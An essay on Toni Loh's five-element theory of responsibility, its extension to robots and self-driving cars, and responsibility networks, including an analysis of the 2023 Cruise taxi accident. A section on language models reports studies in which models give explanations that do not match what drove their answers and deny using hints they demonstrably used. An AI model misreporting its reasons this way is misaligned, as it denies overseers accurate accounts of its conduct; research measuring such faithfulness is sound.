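# Toni (Janina) Loh's relational concept of responsibility and its extension to robots and AI

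## The doctoral work: responsibility as a relation between five elements (2009–2014)

Philosophers usually analyse responsibility as a relation. The German philosopher Toni Loh identifies five elements in this relation: who is responsible, what they are responsible for, before whom they must answer, towards whom they have the responsibility, and by which norms they can be judged. Loh calls these relational elements and holds that a statement about responsibility is complete only when each is specified. On this view, the sentence "X is responsible" is incomplete because it specifies only the first.

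Loh published first as Janina Sombetzki and then as Janina Loh. Universität Wien's *Lebenslauf Dr. Janina Loh* (2017) dates the work on their Berlin dissertation, which Volker Gerhardt and Rahel Jaeggi supervised, from September 2009 to February 2013. They have been professor of applied ethics at Bonn-Rhein-Sieg University since October 2024, according to phil.cologne's *About Toni Loh*.

The dissertation became a book, Sombetzki's *Verantwortung als Begriff, Fähigkeit, Aufgabe* (2014) ("Responsibility as Concept, Capacity, Task"). Its subtitle is "A Three-Level Analysis", and the levels match the three parts in its table of contents. The part on the concept is a structural analysis that includes the five elements. The part on capacity deals with the child, the person and the community. Loh later cites the book on how children learn to bear responsibility and on an autonomous person's responsibility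 for their own life. The part on the task is subtitled "contextualisation".

Loh's *Verantwortung und Roboterethik* (2017), a German overview article, helps explain the word "task". Guilt and duty are adequate concepts while people can see what their actions lead to. Industrial production put so many people and stages between an action and its results that individuals could no longer see those results, and responsibility then became the task of working out who has to answer for what. Bayertz and Beck (2015), in *Soziale Verantwortung*, give the steam engine as an example. As engineers raised the pressure, accidents multiplied. Often no single act had caused them, and nobody had intended or foreseen the harm.

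### The minimal definition

Loh bases the structural analysis on what they call a minimal definition, which states what all talk about responsibility has in common. They derive it from the history of the word. The German *Verantwortung* contains *Antwort* ("answer"), so the first component of the definition is that a responsible person can answer for what they did.

The second component is that responsibility is normative, not only causal. Loh's *Responsibility and Robot Ethics* (2019) treats calling the sun responsible for melting candle wax as a metaphor, because the sun cannot explain itself. Someone who calls a person responsible for a killing names the cause, but also expects the killer to explain the deed and accept the guilt. The third component concerns the subject, whom others take to be autonomous, reflective and capable of judgement.

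Some cases fall between those of the sun and the killer. Williams (2017), in *Verantwortung, Rationalität und Urteil*, a chapter of a handbook that Loh co-edited, points out that one can hold someone responsible for a deed without calling it good or bad. This claims only that the deed came from the person's own agency and not from compulsion, a disturbed mind or a freak accident. Williams adds that the speaker still assumes the person has the abilities needed to act responsibly, and that this is a normative judgement of a kind. Loh's second component therefore still holds in such cases, though in a weaker form than the killing suggests, because responsibility can be normative without any blame.

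### The five elements and the book thief

Loh illustrates the elements with the theft of a book. The subject is the one who has to answer, in this case the thief. A group can also be a subject, which raises the question of how its members share or delegate the responsibility, since each may bear all, part or none of it.

For Loh, the object of the thief's responsibility is the theft, a sequence of actions, rather than the book. In everyday speech, people are said to be responsible for living beings such as children, things such as a father's glasses that they are to fetch from the optician, events such as a robbery, and actions and their consequences. Loh reduces all of these to actions and consequences. Parents, for example, are responsible for a child's well-being, which they secure by doing certain things, and a robbery is an arrangement of actions.

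The object of responsibility can also lie in the past or the future. The thief's responsibility is backward-looking because the theft has already happened, whereas responsibility for something still to be done is forward-looking. "Humans are responsible for climate change" can mean that people caused the change so far or that they have to improve the climate from now on. Unless the speaker specifies which, it is unclear what people are required to do. Loh later treats this case as a network of many responsibilities.

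The thief answers to a judge, who is the authority (German *Instanz*). A court is an external authority and conscience an internal one. Some philosophers have proposed final authorities that nobody can question, such as God or history, but these remain highly controversial. An authority is public when the people involved recognise it, and this recognition gives it some power to impose sanctions. They need not agree with its decisions; a defendant may think a verdict wrong and still accept that the court reached it by a legitimate procedure. Loh also imagines friends who ask a judge of Germany's Federal Court of Justice to settle a quarrel because they want someone impartial. The judge is then a private authority on a moral question and has no official power over them.

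The addressee is the book's owner, whom the theft affects and who is the reason for speaking of responsibility at all. Loh adds two wider candidates, the citizens as a whole and the norm that the thief broke. The same addressee can belong to two responsibilities at once. In another of Loh's examples, a politician says that all children, including her own, suffer from poor schooling and that everyone, including herself, bears responsibility for it. Her children are private addressees of her moral responsibility as a parent and public addressees of a political one.

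The criminal code supplies the last element, the normative criteria, and so makes the thief's responsibility a legal one. If the theft were judged by moral norms, the responsibility would be moral. Loh calls the concept of responsibility "parasitic", a word borrowed from the philosopher Kurt Bayertz, because it has no norms of its own and depends on norms from elsewhere. "One must not kill" can be a moral rule, a religious commandment or a law, depending on who says it and where. It is fairly private when parents teach it to their children and much more public in an Easter sermon.

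### What a subject must be able to do

The third component of the definition leads Loh to three groups of competences. A subject needs all three, and so does an authority.

Communication comes first because answering is an act of communication. The philosopher Wilhelm Weischedel wrote that responsibility exists only where speech is possible. Loh requires only the ability to communicate, since a deaf person who does not speak can also give an account of their actions.

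Autonomy, or the ability to act, has four parts in Loh's analysis:

- knowledge of the consequences of one's actions
- awareness of the context and its history
- personhood, which Loh explains as the perception of the individual as a unity
- some influence on what happens

Loh leaves free will off the list. Most writers on responsibility regard it as a necessary condition, but Loh treats it as at most a precondition of the ability to act and thinks the four parts cover what matters about self-determination. An argument from Williams supports this choice. An action that nothing determined might be a product of chance, so the absence of determination cannot explain what makes an action someone's own.

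Judgement is the third competence. To answer *for* something, a person must not only reply but also measure their conduct against norms, and for that they need reasons. Loh includes reflection and rationality here, along with promising, trust and reliability. The last three are linked to the first two because a person who commits to reasons becomes predictable to others, who can then take their word. Williams draws a similar boundary between people and animals. Some intelligent animals return favours and retaliate for harm, but they cannot put their motives into words or object to a norm, so in Williams's terms they react rather than answer.

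All these abilities come in degrees. Children acquire them over years, and adults communicate, foresee and judge more or less well. Loh concludes that responsibility also comes in degrees and that nobody should ascribe it in an all-or-nothing way. This is plausible for moral responsibility, but it does not follow from the premise alone, because a sharp threshold can apply to a gradual ability. Political maturity, for example, develops slowly, but people gain the right to vote at a fixed age. Combining three separate scales into one also requires further argument, because someone may judge a situation perfectly and have almost no influence on it. Loh later criticizes a different feature of this part of the theory, its reliance on properties that a single being has or lacks.

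### Is the addressee a position of its own?

Many writers on responsibility do without a separate addressee. Loh lists Bayertz among those who think it unnecessary, and Weischedel and the sociologist Alfred Schütz among those who merge it with the authority. Laukötter (2025) still merges the two in *Dimensionen der Verantwortung*, where she follows the philosopher Christian Neuhäuser and divides responsibility into who is responsible, for what, and towards whom. A single person or group fills the last position, which Loh splits into addressee and authority.

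The theft example supports Loh's distinction, since the judge has lost no book and the owner cannot pass sentence. The distinction is clearer in the case of a newborn. Parents owe the child care, and if they neglect the child, a family court can call them to account but the child cannot. An analyst who has only one position for both must leave out either the child or the court.

The two positions remain distinct even when one person holds both, as when someone breaks a promise to a friend and the friend demands an explanation. A defender of the merger could reply that the two often coincide in this way, but Bayertz and Beck still count four elements even though they observe that subject, object, norms and authority all coincide in the individual conscience.

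The example of the newborn also supports the other half of Loh's claim, that an addressee needs none of the three competences. An authority has to hear and weigh an answer, but an addressee only has to matter, so Loh accepts anything to which people ascribe a value, living or not. To stress the addressee's importance, Loh quotes Birgit Albs's slogan "no plaintiff, no judge". The slogan fits this claim badly, because a plaintiff has to speak up and so needs at least the first competence.

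Loh's remark that the violated norm can itself be an addressee raises a greater difficulty. Suppose a driver runs a red light on an empty road at night and nobody suffers. If the addressee is the traffic law, the same law fills two positions, as the standard for judging the driver's conduct and as the reason for the responsibility. Since every responsibility involves some norm, there would then always be an addressee, and naming it would add nothing. Loh could instead name the citizens as the addressee, since they all depend on drivers stopping at red lights. Treating the addressee as a separate element is convincing when it is a being or a thing that people value, but much less so when it is a rule.

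### Why five?

Loh claims that the five elements follow from the minimal definition. Answering involves someone who answers, something they answer for and someone who receives the answer, which gives the subject, object and authority. The other two elements, the addressee and the criteria, come from the normative component. Loh argues that a normative connection, unlike a causal one, needs a reason, which the addressee provides, and a standard, which the criteria provide.

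Loh credits Schütz with being the first to address explicitly how many elements responsibility has, and he counted two. Later authors count three or four, Hans Lenk and Matthias Maring count six, including the addressee, and Günter Ropohl counts seven. *Leitbegriff Verantwortung*, a teaching sheet from the school server of the German state of Baden-Württemberg, also lists five elements, but it has a time window in place of the addressee.

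| Analysis | Positions |
|---|---|
| Schütz | object, authority |
| Laukötter, after Neuhäuser | subject, object, the one towards whom |
| Bayertz and Beck | subject, object, norms, authority |
| *Leitbegriff Verantwortung* | subject, object, authority, norms, time window |
| Loh | subject, object, authority, addressee, norms |

Bayertz and Beck offer the most instructive rival account because they start from nearly the same place as Loh. They too derive the word from answering and separate norms from causes, but they arrive at "at least" four positions. The definition therefore does not require a position for the addressee, nor does it rule out a sixth element. Loh treats time as a feature of the object, and the domain of a responsibility (legal, moral, political) as a product of its norms, but someone else could reasonably give either a position of its own. The accuser could also have one.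 Bayertz and Beck insist that people are not simply responsible but are made so by others who confront them. Loh's scheme has no separate position for whoever does the confronting, such as a public prosecutor, who is neither the judge nor the owner of the book.

"Exactly five" is better understood as a decision about which questions to answer separately. The example of the newborn is a good reason to prefer five elements to four, but the definition contains no comparable reason to exclude a sixth. Laukötter, who works with three, notes that more finely divided analyses exist and treats them as alternatives rather than errors.

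Loh acknowledges a problem that adding more positions would not solve. Normative criteria need a justification, which has to appeal to further norms, which need a justification in turn, "and so on ad infinitum" (*Responsibility and Robot Ethics*). In 2017 Loh instead described the problem as a circle, in which an autonomous person who takes responsibility for their own life judges it by norms that come from that same person. The circle is a different defect from the endless chain, but it also leaves the norms without a foundation.

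The admission also means that the addressee cannot supply the reason that a normative claim needs. Taking the book wrongs its owner only if some norm protects property, so the chain cannot stop at the owner. The five elements thus identify the norms by which someone has to answer, but they don't determine whether those norms are any good. All five are present when a gangster answers to the boss for a bungled robbery, towards the rest of the gang and by the gang's rules, just as they are when the thief answers in court.

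## Can a robot be the one who is responsible? (2016–2019)

Loh began working on robots during their first postdoctoral job, in Kiel, when the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn invited them to join a project on responsibility between humans and machines. Misselhorn asked whether Loh would like to try out their concept of responsibility on machines, at least in thought. Loh gives this account in *Dass Roboter uns Emotionen vorgaukeln, kann sehr wichtig sein*, a podcast transcript (Wendland, Lahn and Vetter, 2021).

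The papers that followed are about whether a machine can be the subject of responsibility, the one who is responsible. A subject needs communication, autonomy and judgement, so the answer depends on whether any machine has these three competences. If none does, people can call a robot responsible only in the causal sense, as when they call the sun responsible for melting wax.

Loh places the question within robot ethics, where one field asks whether robots are moral agents and another whether they are moral patients. A moral agent can act morally. A moral patient deserves moral consideration, if only because it is useful to someone, so a car or a smartphone can be one. Every agent is also a patient, but most patients cannot act morally. The legal scholar Kate Darling, for example, argues for robot rights without claiming that robots are agents. Her reason resembles Kant's argument that cruelty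 to animals is wrong because it brutalises the people who commit it. Whether a robot can be the subject of responsibility, the one who is responsible, depends only on whether it is a moral agent.

### What counts as a robot

*Responsibility and Robot Ethics* extends a definition of Misselhorn's to six conditions. A robot is an electro-mechanical machine with

- some form of independent body
- at least one processor
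- sensors that collect information about the world
- effectors or actuators that turn signals into mechanical processes
- behaviour that is autonomous, or at least appears so
- the ability to influence its environment

Loh regards each condition as necessary and the six together as sufficient. Computers fail the last condition and perhaps the first. Drones and the surgical system DaVinci fail the fifth, and Loh also excludes chatbots and medical assistance systems. Loh admits that "body", "autonomy" and "influence" need further explanation. The definition is stricter than Loh's usage in the earlier German book chapter *Roboterethik* (Sombetzki 2016), which treated "robot" and "artificial system" as synonyms.

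The definition sets the subject matter of robot ethics, but it doesn't determine who can be responsible. None of the three competences requires a body or an actuator, so a chatbot could in principle have them without being a robot. Loh doesn't apply the definition strictly either, and in the 2019 article counts MedEthEx, an expert system for medical ethics, among the "very few robots" with a higher moral status, although it is a computer program.

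### Acting as if

Loh's main source is *Moral Machines* (2009) by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen. They discuss the driverless trains of London, Paris and Copenhagen, which stop whenever people are on the track, even though stopping suddenly may injure passengers. Loh adds a self-driving ambulance that is carrying a badly injured teenager when another teenager steps into the road. The ambulance can either brake, which would kill the patient, or drive on, which would kill the pedestrian. Either way, its behaviour follows some moral principle. Neither the trains nor the ambulance act morally in the full sense, but from the outside their situations resemble ones in which a person would have to make a moral decision.

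Wallach and Allen's idea of functional equivalence concerns whether a machine behaves as if it understood or felt something, rather than whether it really does. A computer can represent emotions without having them and may be able to function as if it understood symbols. Loh calls this a version of the weak AI thesis, which holds that machines can only simulate intelligence, while the strong thesis holds that they could really have it. Loh also points out that people already rely on something similar with each other, because nobody can prove that another person is conscious or has free will.

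In the second part of *Verantwortung und Roboterethik* (2018), Loh explains that, for functional equivalence, a competence matters only for its function within responsibility. The function of answering is to let others learn why the subject acted and judge it on that basis. A machine that talks fluently but gives reasons unrelated to its behaviour would therefore lack a functional equivalent of the first competence.

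Wallach and Allen measure moral agency on two scales, autonomy and sensitivity to values. A hammer scores zero on both. A gun with a child lock has no autonomy, but its design reflects a little concern for safety. An autopilot has much more autonomy and not much sensitivity to values, and with MedEthEx it is the other way round. From these scales they derive three levels of agency:

- Operational agents, such as the autopilot, remain "totally within the control" of their designers and users.
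- Functional agents, such as MedEthEx, can themselves assess moral challenges and respond to them.
- Full moral agents are, so far, only human beings.

Loh complains that Wallach and Allen say little about where one level ends and the next begins. Loh tries to draw the lines more sharply by adding a list of kinds of autonomy and a classification of algorithms.

### Four kinds of autonomy

The list comes from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, and Loh credits the idea of using it to Wulf Loh, their partner and co-author. Personal autonomy is the ability to form values, goals and ultimate ends, and moral autonomy is the ability to reflect on one's own moral principles. Loh reserves both kinds for humans for the foreseeable future, because it is hard to see how a machine could achieve even a functional equivalent of wanting different desires from the ones it has.

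The other two kinds of autonomy seem achievable for robots. Rational autonomy means acting on the weightiest reasons, which algorithms might represent. Agential autonomy means that behaviour is genuine action, which outside factors do not wholly determine. Loh suggests that a robot could match this functionally by changing its internal states without an external stimulus.

This last condition is too easy to meet. An alarm clock changes its internal state every second without any stimulus, and nobody would call its ringing an action. Agential autonomy would also require that the internal changes be connected to the machine's reasons for what it does next. Misselhorn's account of autonomy, which Loh reports in the same papers, comes closer. On this account, an agent is autonomous when internal factors that it partly controls determine its actions, and it matters little whether those factors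 came from upbringing or programming. Loh remarks that one could see programming as a "hard" form of upbringing.

### Three classes of algorithm

Loh's classification depends on what an algorithm does when it receives the same input twice. The examples in the table are not Loh's.

| Class | Same input leads to | Example | Loh's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | the same output by the same steps | adding up a column of figures from top to bottom | little more than a tool |
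| Determined but not deterministic | the same output by steps that can vary | sorting names after picking at random which to compare first | operational |
| Non-determined | outputs that can vary | simulating the throw of a die | functional |

A machine's rating depends on the class that predominates in it. Loh bases the ranking on leeway. In *Roboterethik*, a 2017 magazine article with the same title as the chapter, Loh explains that a purely deterministic machine has no leeway, whereas a non-determined one has some in both its steps and its results. Loh connects this leeway with learning and assumes that a machine can learn only if it runs on non-determined algorithms.

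Loh also uses the scheme to rank machines as moral patients. Some views give intrinsic value only to humans, others only to beings that can suffer. Loh proposes another, "mathenocentrism", which gives it to whatever can learn. Operational robots would have only a high instrumental value. This ranking relies heavily on a classification that Sombetzki described in a footnote as only a first rough idea that still had to be worked out with computer scientists. The 2019 article still uses the classification in much the same form, though it often qualifies its claims with "might".

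### Kismet, Cog and driving systems

Kismet, a robot head from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, moves its ears, eyes and lips, babbles, and reacts to voices. Loh finds that it has a rudimentary ability to communicate and hardly any judgement. Autonomy is the greatest difficulty, because Kismet has very little knowledge, awareness of context, personhood or influence. Loh follows Wallach and Allen in rating it as operational and compares calling it responsible to calling an infant or an animal responsible.

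Cog is a humanoid robot that can handle objects. After many attempts to set a toy car rolling, it pushed the car only from the front or from behind, because the car did not move when pushed from the side. Nobody had programmed it to do this. Loh therefore rates Cog as a weak functional agent, or at least a strong operational one, and compares it to a very young child.

Loh thinks driving systems communicate and judge at least as well as Cog, but ranks them lower, as operational agents, because they use only determined algorithms and cannot learn. In 2017, Loh adds that there are good reasons to keep their autonomy strictly limited.

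In 2019 Loh concluded that no machine could yet bear responsibility, if bearing it requires the three competences. People have to learn these competences, and machines could not yet learn in moral contexts, or at most in weakly moral ones. Loh also held that moral action takes experience and a feel for the situation, which a machine can acquire only with a body. Loh therefore expected the most from robots such as iCub and Roboy, whose designers took children's development as a model.

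The comparisons with children fit this verdict better than they fit the ratings. Nobody holds an infant responsible for anything, so a machine with the responsibility of an infant has none. A very young child may bear a little, because the child is beginning to grasp that some things are forbidden. Cog learned how a toy car rolls. This is knowledge of consequences, which belongs to Loh's second competence, and it is not evidence of the third, the ability to judge one's conduct against norms.

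Misselhorn reaches the same verdict for different reasons, writing in *Roboterethik* that autonomous machines are moral agents in a limited sense but bear no moral responsibility because they lack free will, causality, intention and knowledge. Loh does not require free will, so Loh's "not yet" could turn into a "yes" on evidence that would not change Misselhorn's verdict. By 2020 Loh had doubts about the question itself. When Wendland and colleagues asked whether robots can act morally, Loh answered "jein", German for yes and no, because the question takes human agency as its standard.

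### Where the algorithm scheme fails

Loh does not test the scheme against counterexamples. A simple one is a machine that runs mainly on a random number generator. The generator is non-determined, since it can give a different output every time, so the scheme as written would count the machine as a functional agent, even though the generator neither learns nor responds to reasons. Loh could reply that non-determination is necessary but not sufficient for learning. The scheme would then need a further condition, and that condition would mostly determine which machines count as functional agents.

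Learning does not require non-determination either. A program can learn by a fixed rule, so that it ends up with the same result whenever it starts from the same settings and receives the same examples in the same order. After training, a neural network (a program that adjusts many internal numbers to fit examples) can return the same output for the same input every time, although everything it does is the product of learning.

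The assumption may come from an ambiguity in the word "input". After its attempts, Cog pushed the same toy car in the same position differently from before. Every learner is non-determined in this sense. But if the input includes all of Cog's earlier attempts, a fixed rule could have produced both pushes. The scheme does not specify which sense it uses. Learning requires past experience to change later behaviour, whether or not chance is involved.

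Loh's own examples fit the scheme poorly. Kismet is rated operational, so it should be determined but not deterministic, and Sombetzki makes the rating conditional on this. In 2017 Loh leaves open whether Kismet is purely deterministic. The articles of 2018 and 2019 state that its algorithms give only deterministic results, which would put it close to the hammer. Perhaps the articles use "deterministic" loosely to mean "determined". MedEthEx, as an adviser on medical ethics, ought to give the same advice in two identical cases. If it does, the scheme makes it operational at best, although Loh confirms its functional status.

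The scheme also conflicts with the account of autonomy that Loh takes from Misselhorn, on which autonomy is determination by the agent itself, not the absence of determination. As Williams argued about free will, randomness does not make an action more one's own. A better test would be whether a machine's behaviour changes in response to good reasons and experience.

### Loh's conditions in 2026

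Large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, are a harder case than Kismet. Loh's papers do not discuss these models, so what follows extends Loh's conditions to them.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give different answers and explanations when it receives the same input twice. Under the algorithm scheme, this makes the model non-determined and so functional. But a developer can largely remove the variation by setting the model always to choose the most likely next word. The model would then drop to operational status, which is an odd result because it would still have everything it had learned.

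Communication is the competence that has changed most since Kismet's babble. Language models can explain what they did at any length, but whether they can answer for it depends on whether the explanations match what drove the behaviour. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* with 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered yes-or-no style questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answers. A second model then predicted how the first would answer a similar question with one or two details changed, once without the explanation and once with it. If the explanation gives the criteria the first model actually used, it should improve the prediction.

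The researchers used 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets and averaged the results over five predicting models. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80 to 84 per cent, for instance, the explanations have removed 4 of the 20 points of error, a gain of 20 per cent. The gains in the study ranged from 11 to 36.5 per cent. A model's own explanations also helped more than other models' explanations of the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks.

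Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong prediction. In one case, a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

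This case is relevant to judgement as well as communication. A judge who accepted the first explanation would assess the model by a norm that it stopped following when the victims changed. Each model answered each question only once, so chance may explain some of the reversals, but a model that follows a principle only by chance does not act on it either.

Other work is less favourable. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, reports that models change their answers when the options in a multiple-choice question are reordered, then give logical-sounding reasons that don't mention the order. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which models denied seeing a hint that they had demonstrably used. These studies plant a misleading cue and check whether the model admits its influence, whereas Mayne and colleagues measure how much an explanation reveals across ordinary cases, so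 the findings are compatible. Together they suggest that language models are answerable to some degree. This is relevant because Loh thinks that all the competences come in degrees, but an authority has to decide about a single act and cannot tell whether an explanation of that act is good or misleading just by reading it.

Taken literally, Loh's remark that machines cannot learn in moral contexts is out of date. Developers train language models on people's ratings of their answers, and these ratings cover harm as well as accuracy. The car dilemma raises doubt about whether the models learn norms this way or only learn which answers people approve of.

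The body requirement has also become harder to apply, because engineers can use a general-purpose language model to plan a robot's actions. The same model is not a robot while it answers questions on a screen, but it could become part of one when someone connects it to a physical body. Because the connection alone would not teach it anything about right and wrong, the exclusion of chatbots looks less important. This does not refute Loh's claim that moral competence needs bodily experience.

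Whether driving systems "cannot learn" depends on what counts as learning. Developers train neural networks for driving on recorded examples, for instance to recognise pedestrians, and can then stop changing the network before the car goes on the road. If training counts as learning, such a system has learned far more than Cog did, and Loh's reason for ranking it lower disappears. If only learning on the road counts, the car keeps its operational rating, but a language model that no longer changes after its release must get the same rating. Recognising a pedestrian is also different from understanding why one must not run her over. A car that kept learning in traffic might rise in Loh's ranking, but its makers would find it harder to guarantee that it still brakes for pedestrians.

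## Dividing responsibility among many parties: the case of self-driving cars (2017–2019)

If a self-driving car cannot be the subject of responsibility, someone else has to be responsible when it injures a person. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody can be, because a learning machine changes the rules it follows during use, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can foresee what it will do. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, describes such a gap as a case in which no human had enough control over the harm or knew enough about how it would come about.

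Some writers leave the subject position empty and call "the system" responsible. Loh dismisses "system" here as an empty word. The concept of responsibility is meant for working out who has to answer for what, which is impossible if nobody fills the subject position. Coeckelbergh and Loh (2020), in *Transformations of Responsibility in the Age of Automation*, add that anyone who defines responsibility minimally, as answering, has already accepted that someone answers.

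Matthias could agree with all of this. A responsibility without a subject is incomplete, and a responsibility gap is a case in which people look for a subject and find none. Loh therefore also has to show that there are subjects to find, which is the purpose of the responsibility network.

### Responsibility networks

Loh took the term from Christian Neuhäuser, on a suggestion of Wulf Loh's, and elaborated on it. *Responsibility and Robot Ethics* gives responsibility networks six features:

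- They are enormous in scale.
- It is very hard to identify the subjects or other elements, such as the authority or the normative criteria.
- They occur where it is unclear whether anyone can define concrete responsibilities at all.
- They combine several different responsibilities.
- The parties hold different positions, so that the subject of one responsibility may be the object of another and the authority in a third.
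- The elements often overlap.

Loh illustrates the overlap with the example of parents. Children are the addressees of their parents' responsibility and also its object, since the parents are responsible for their well-being. A family is too small to be a network. Loh's examples of responsibility networks are those for the climate, the global financial market and road traffic.

The parties in road traffic include drivers, owners, sellers, programmers, designers, lawyers, driving instructors, pedestrians and the general public. Loh counts the person in the driver's seat as a party even when the car drives itself. No small group could answer for traffic as a whole, so Loh divides it into smaller objects of responsibility. These include the moral and economic responsibility for getting people from A to B safely and quickly, the aesthetic responsibility for pleasant streets, and the moral responsibility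 for preparing children and young drivers for the ethical challenges of traffic. Each has its own subjects, authorities, addressees and norms. For instance, a driving instructor might answer to the licensing office for how well pupils learn, while a street planner would answer to the city council.

This division is Loh's best reply to Matthias, although Loh does not present it as one. A programmer may not be able to foresee a particular collision, but can foresee that a system tested only in daylight may fail at night. Testing is a smaller object of responsibility than the collision, and the programmer knows about it and can influence it. Kiener goes further and argues that AI produces an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap.

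Even when responsibility is divided among many parties, there can still be a death for which nobody is to blame. If everyone responsible for testing, warnings and maintenance took care and the car kills someone anyway, nobody in the network has neglected a responsibility. Somebody can still have the forward-looking responsibility to compensate the family and correct the software. Whether the lack of anyone to blame counts as a gap depends on whether every road death must be somebody's fault, which few people believe about ordinary cars.

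Under Loh's rule for dividing responsibility, each party involved bears it to the extent that it has the three competences. This rule is incomplete. Two equally capable engineers may have worked on the same car, one on the brakes and the other on the radio. If the brakes fail, the engineer who worked on them bears more responsibility, even though both have the same competences.

The rule also fits poorly with Loh's argument that the car is not a subject of responsibility because there are always better qualified humans. If responsibility follows competence by degrees, a slightly competent car should have a slight share. A learner driver doesn't lose all responsibility because the instructor is more competent. Loh would do better to rely on the earlier finding that the car's competences are too weak for it to answer for anything, which would hold even if no humans were involved.

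The car can, however, be an object of responsibility, since people have to design, maintain and inspect it, though strictly the object is then these actions, not the car itself. Loh adds that the car could "even" be an addressee, since it has some value, but this value is only instrumental. The brakes are kept in order for the sake of the people in and around the car, so these people are the more plausible addressees.

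### Car and driver as a hybrid system

The network first appeared in Loh and Loh's (2017) chapter on self-driving cars, *Autonomy and Responsibility in Hybrid Systems*, which distributes responsibility among the engineers, the driver and the driving system. The chapter treats the car and its driver as a hybrid system, a unit that can bear a shared responsibility different from that of the other parties. Traffic rules cover most of what this unit has to do, but not dilemmas in which every option harms someone, as with the ambulance and the two teenagers. Loh and Loh conclude that as long as the car has something like a driver, she bears the responsibility for these moral decisions. This fits Loh's view that only humans have moral autonomy, since the driver is then the only part of the unit that can reflect on the principles involved.

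*Responsibility and Robot Ethics* describes a division of powers that would let drivers settle moral dilemmas in advance, since a driver who is reading a newspaper cannot settle one in half a second. Users have what Loh calls the moral competence, the power to decide how a machine behaves by personalising it. Manufacturers or the law have what she calls the competence-competence, the power to decide on the framework values that users cannot change. A driver might choose between protecting the passengers and minimising harm overall, but only if the manufacturer and the law allow both options.

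In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) reports two objections by the philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin to holding users responsible for crashes. First, crashes will be so rare that nobody can expect drivers to stay alert enough to prevent them. Second, all users impose the same risk on others, so only bad luck distinguishes those whose cars hurt someone. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would make all users share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance.

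The point about alertness does not apply to a choice that the driver made calmly beforehand. The point about luck does apply, but it leads to a different conclusion, that two drivers who chose the same setting are equally responsible for choosing it, whether or not their cars ever faced a dilemma.

A robotaxi has no driver, only a passenger who picks a destination, so the hybrid system has lost its human half. Loh and Loh's condition for making the driver responsible is therefore not met, and the moral decisions pass to whoever determines the car's behaviour in advance, mainly the manufacturer and the operating company. Loh's 2019 conclusion is broadly the same: where a machine lacks the necessary competences, its designers and users bear the responsibility. Loh adds that the relationship between more capable machines and their makers might one day resemble that between nearly grown children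 and their parents. The machines could then relieve their makers of some of the responsibility, but never all of it.

### The Cruise accident of October 2023

An accident in San Francisco shows how the scheme works without a driver. The analysis here applies Loh's scheme and is not Loh's own.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). According to Cruise's recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and therefore made the car pull over. The human driver had left the scene.

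The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the suspension order, the video Cruise showed officials the day after the accident ended with the car's first stop. Cruise disputed this and said it had shown them the full video.

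In September 2024, an NHTSA consent order required Cruise to pay a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports. In November, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine.

| Subject | Object | Authority | Addressee | Normative criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver of the first car | hitting the pedestrian and leaving the scene | criminal court | the pedestrian | California traffic and criminal law |
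| Cruise | operating a taxi that hit and dragged her | civil court | the pedestrian | liability law |
| Cruise | leaving the dragging out of its crash report | NHTSA and a federal court | road users, whom crash reports help to protect | federal reporting rules and criminal law |
| Cruise | making its cars safe before they return to the road | California DMV | road users in California | state rules for driverless cars |
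| Cruise's engineers and managers | deciding what a car does after a collision | their consciences | pedestrians and passengers | moral and professional norms |
| California DMV | allowing driverless cars on public roads | state legislature | road users in California | state vehicle law |

The pedestrian is the addressee of what Cruise did on the street, while the regulators are the authorities to whom it had to account for its reports and its cars. Compensating her would therefore not have settled the matter of the false report, nor did the fines compensate her. An analysis with a single position for "towards whom" would make it harder to see why Cruise had to compensate her and also pay the fines. The DMV is both an authority that judges Cruise and a subject that must itself answer for granting the permits.

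Some entries are open to dispute. Since Cruise misled NHTSA, one could name the agency as an addressee of the false report as well as an authority. Loh expects such overlaps in a network.

The car does not have to be a subject in any of the rows, and the accident is not a clear case of Matthias's gap. The engineers may not have foreseen that the software would misclassify this collision as a side impact, but they could still have asked what a car should do when it has hit someone and has not located that person.

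The table does not show how large each share is. The first driver started the accident, and the taxi then caused further injuries that the pedestrian might otherwise have escaped. Dividing the harm between them requires medical evidence about which injuries came from which event, and a rule for those that came from both. The table also does not show how to divide the blame within Cruise between the engineers who designed the software and the managers who deployed it.

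### Who supervises the car?

Nyholm offers another way to find the responsible humans. He rejects the assumption that self-driving cars act independently, arguing that they pursue goals, respond to their surroundings and follow rules under the supervision of people who can stop or correct them. He does not regard the cars as responsible agents because they cannot discuss criticism of their conduct and then defend or change what they do.

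Nyholm compares the car to a small child. A child who plays with toys while the parents watch is acting on its own initiative, whereas a child who rakes leaves because a parent said so is taking part in the parent's project, even if the child does most of the work. The car resembles the child with the rake, because people choose its destination and its rules. Nyholm then imagines an adult who robs a bank with a child. The adult is responsible, even though the child carries the gun and does most of the work.

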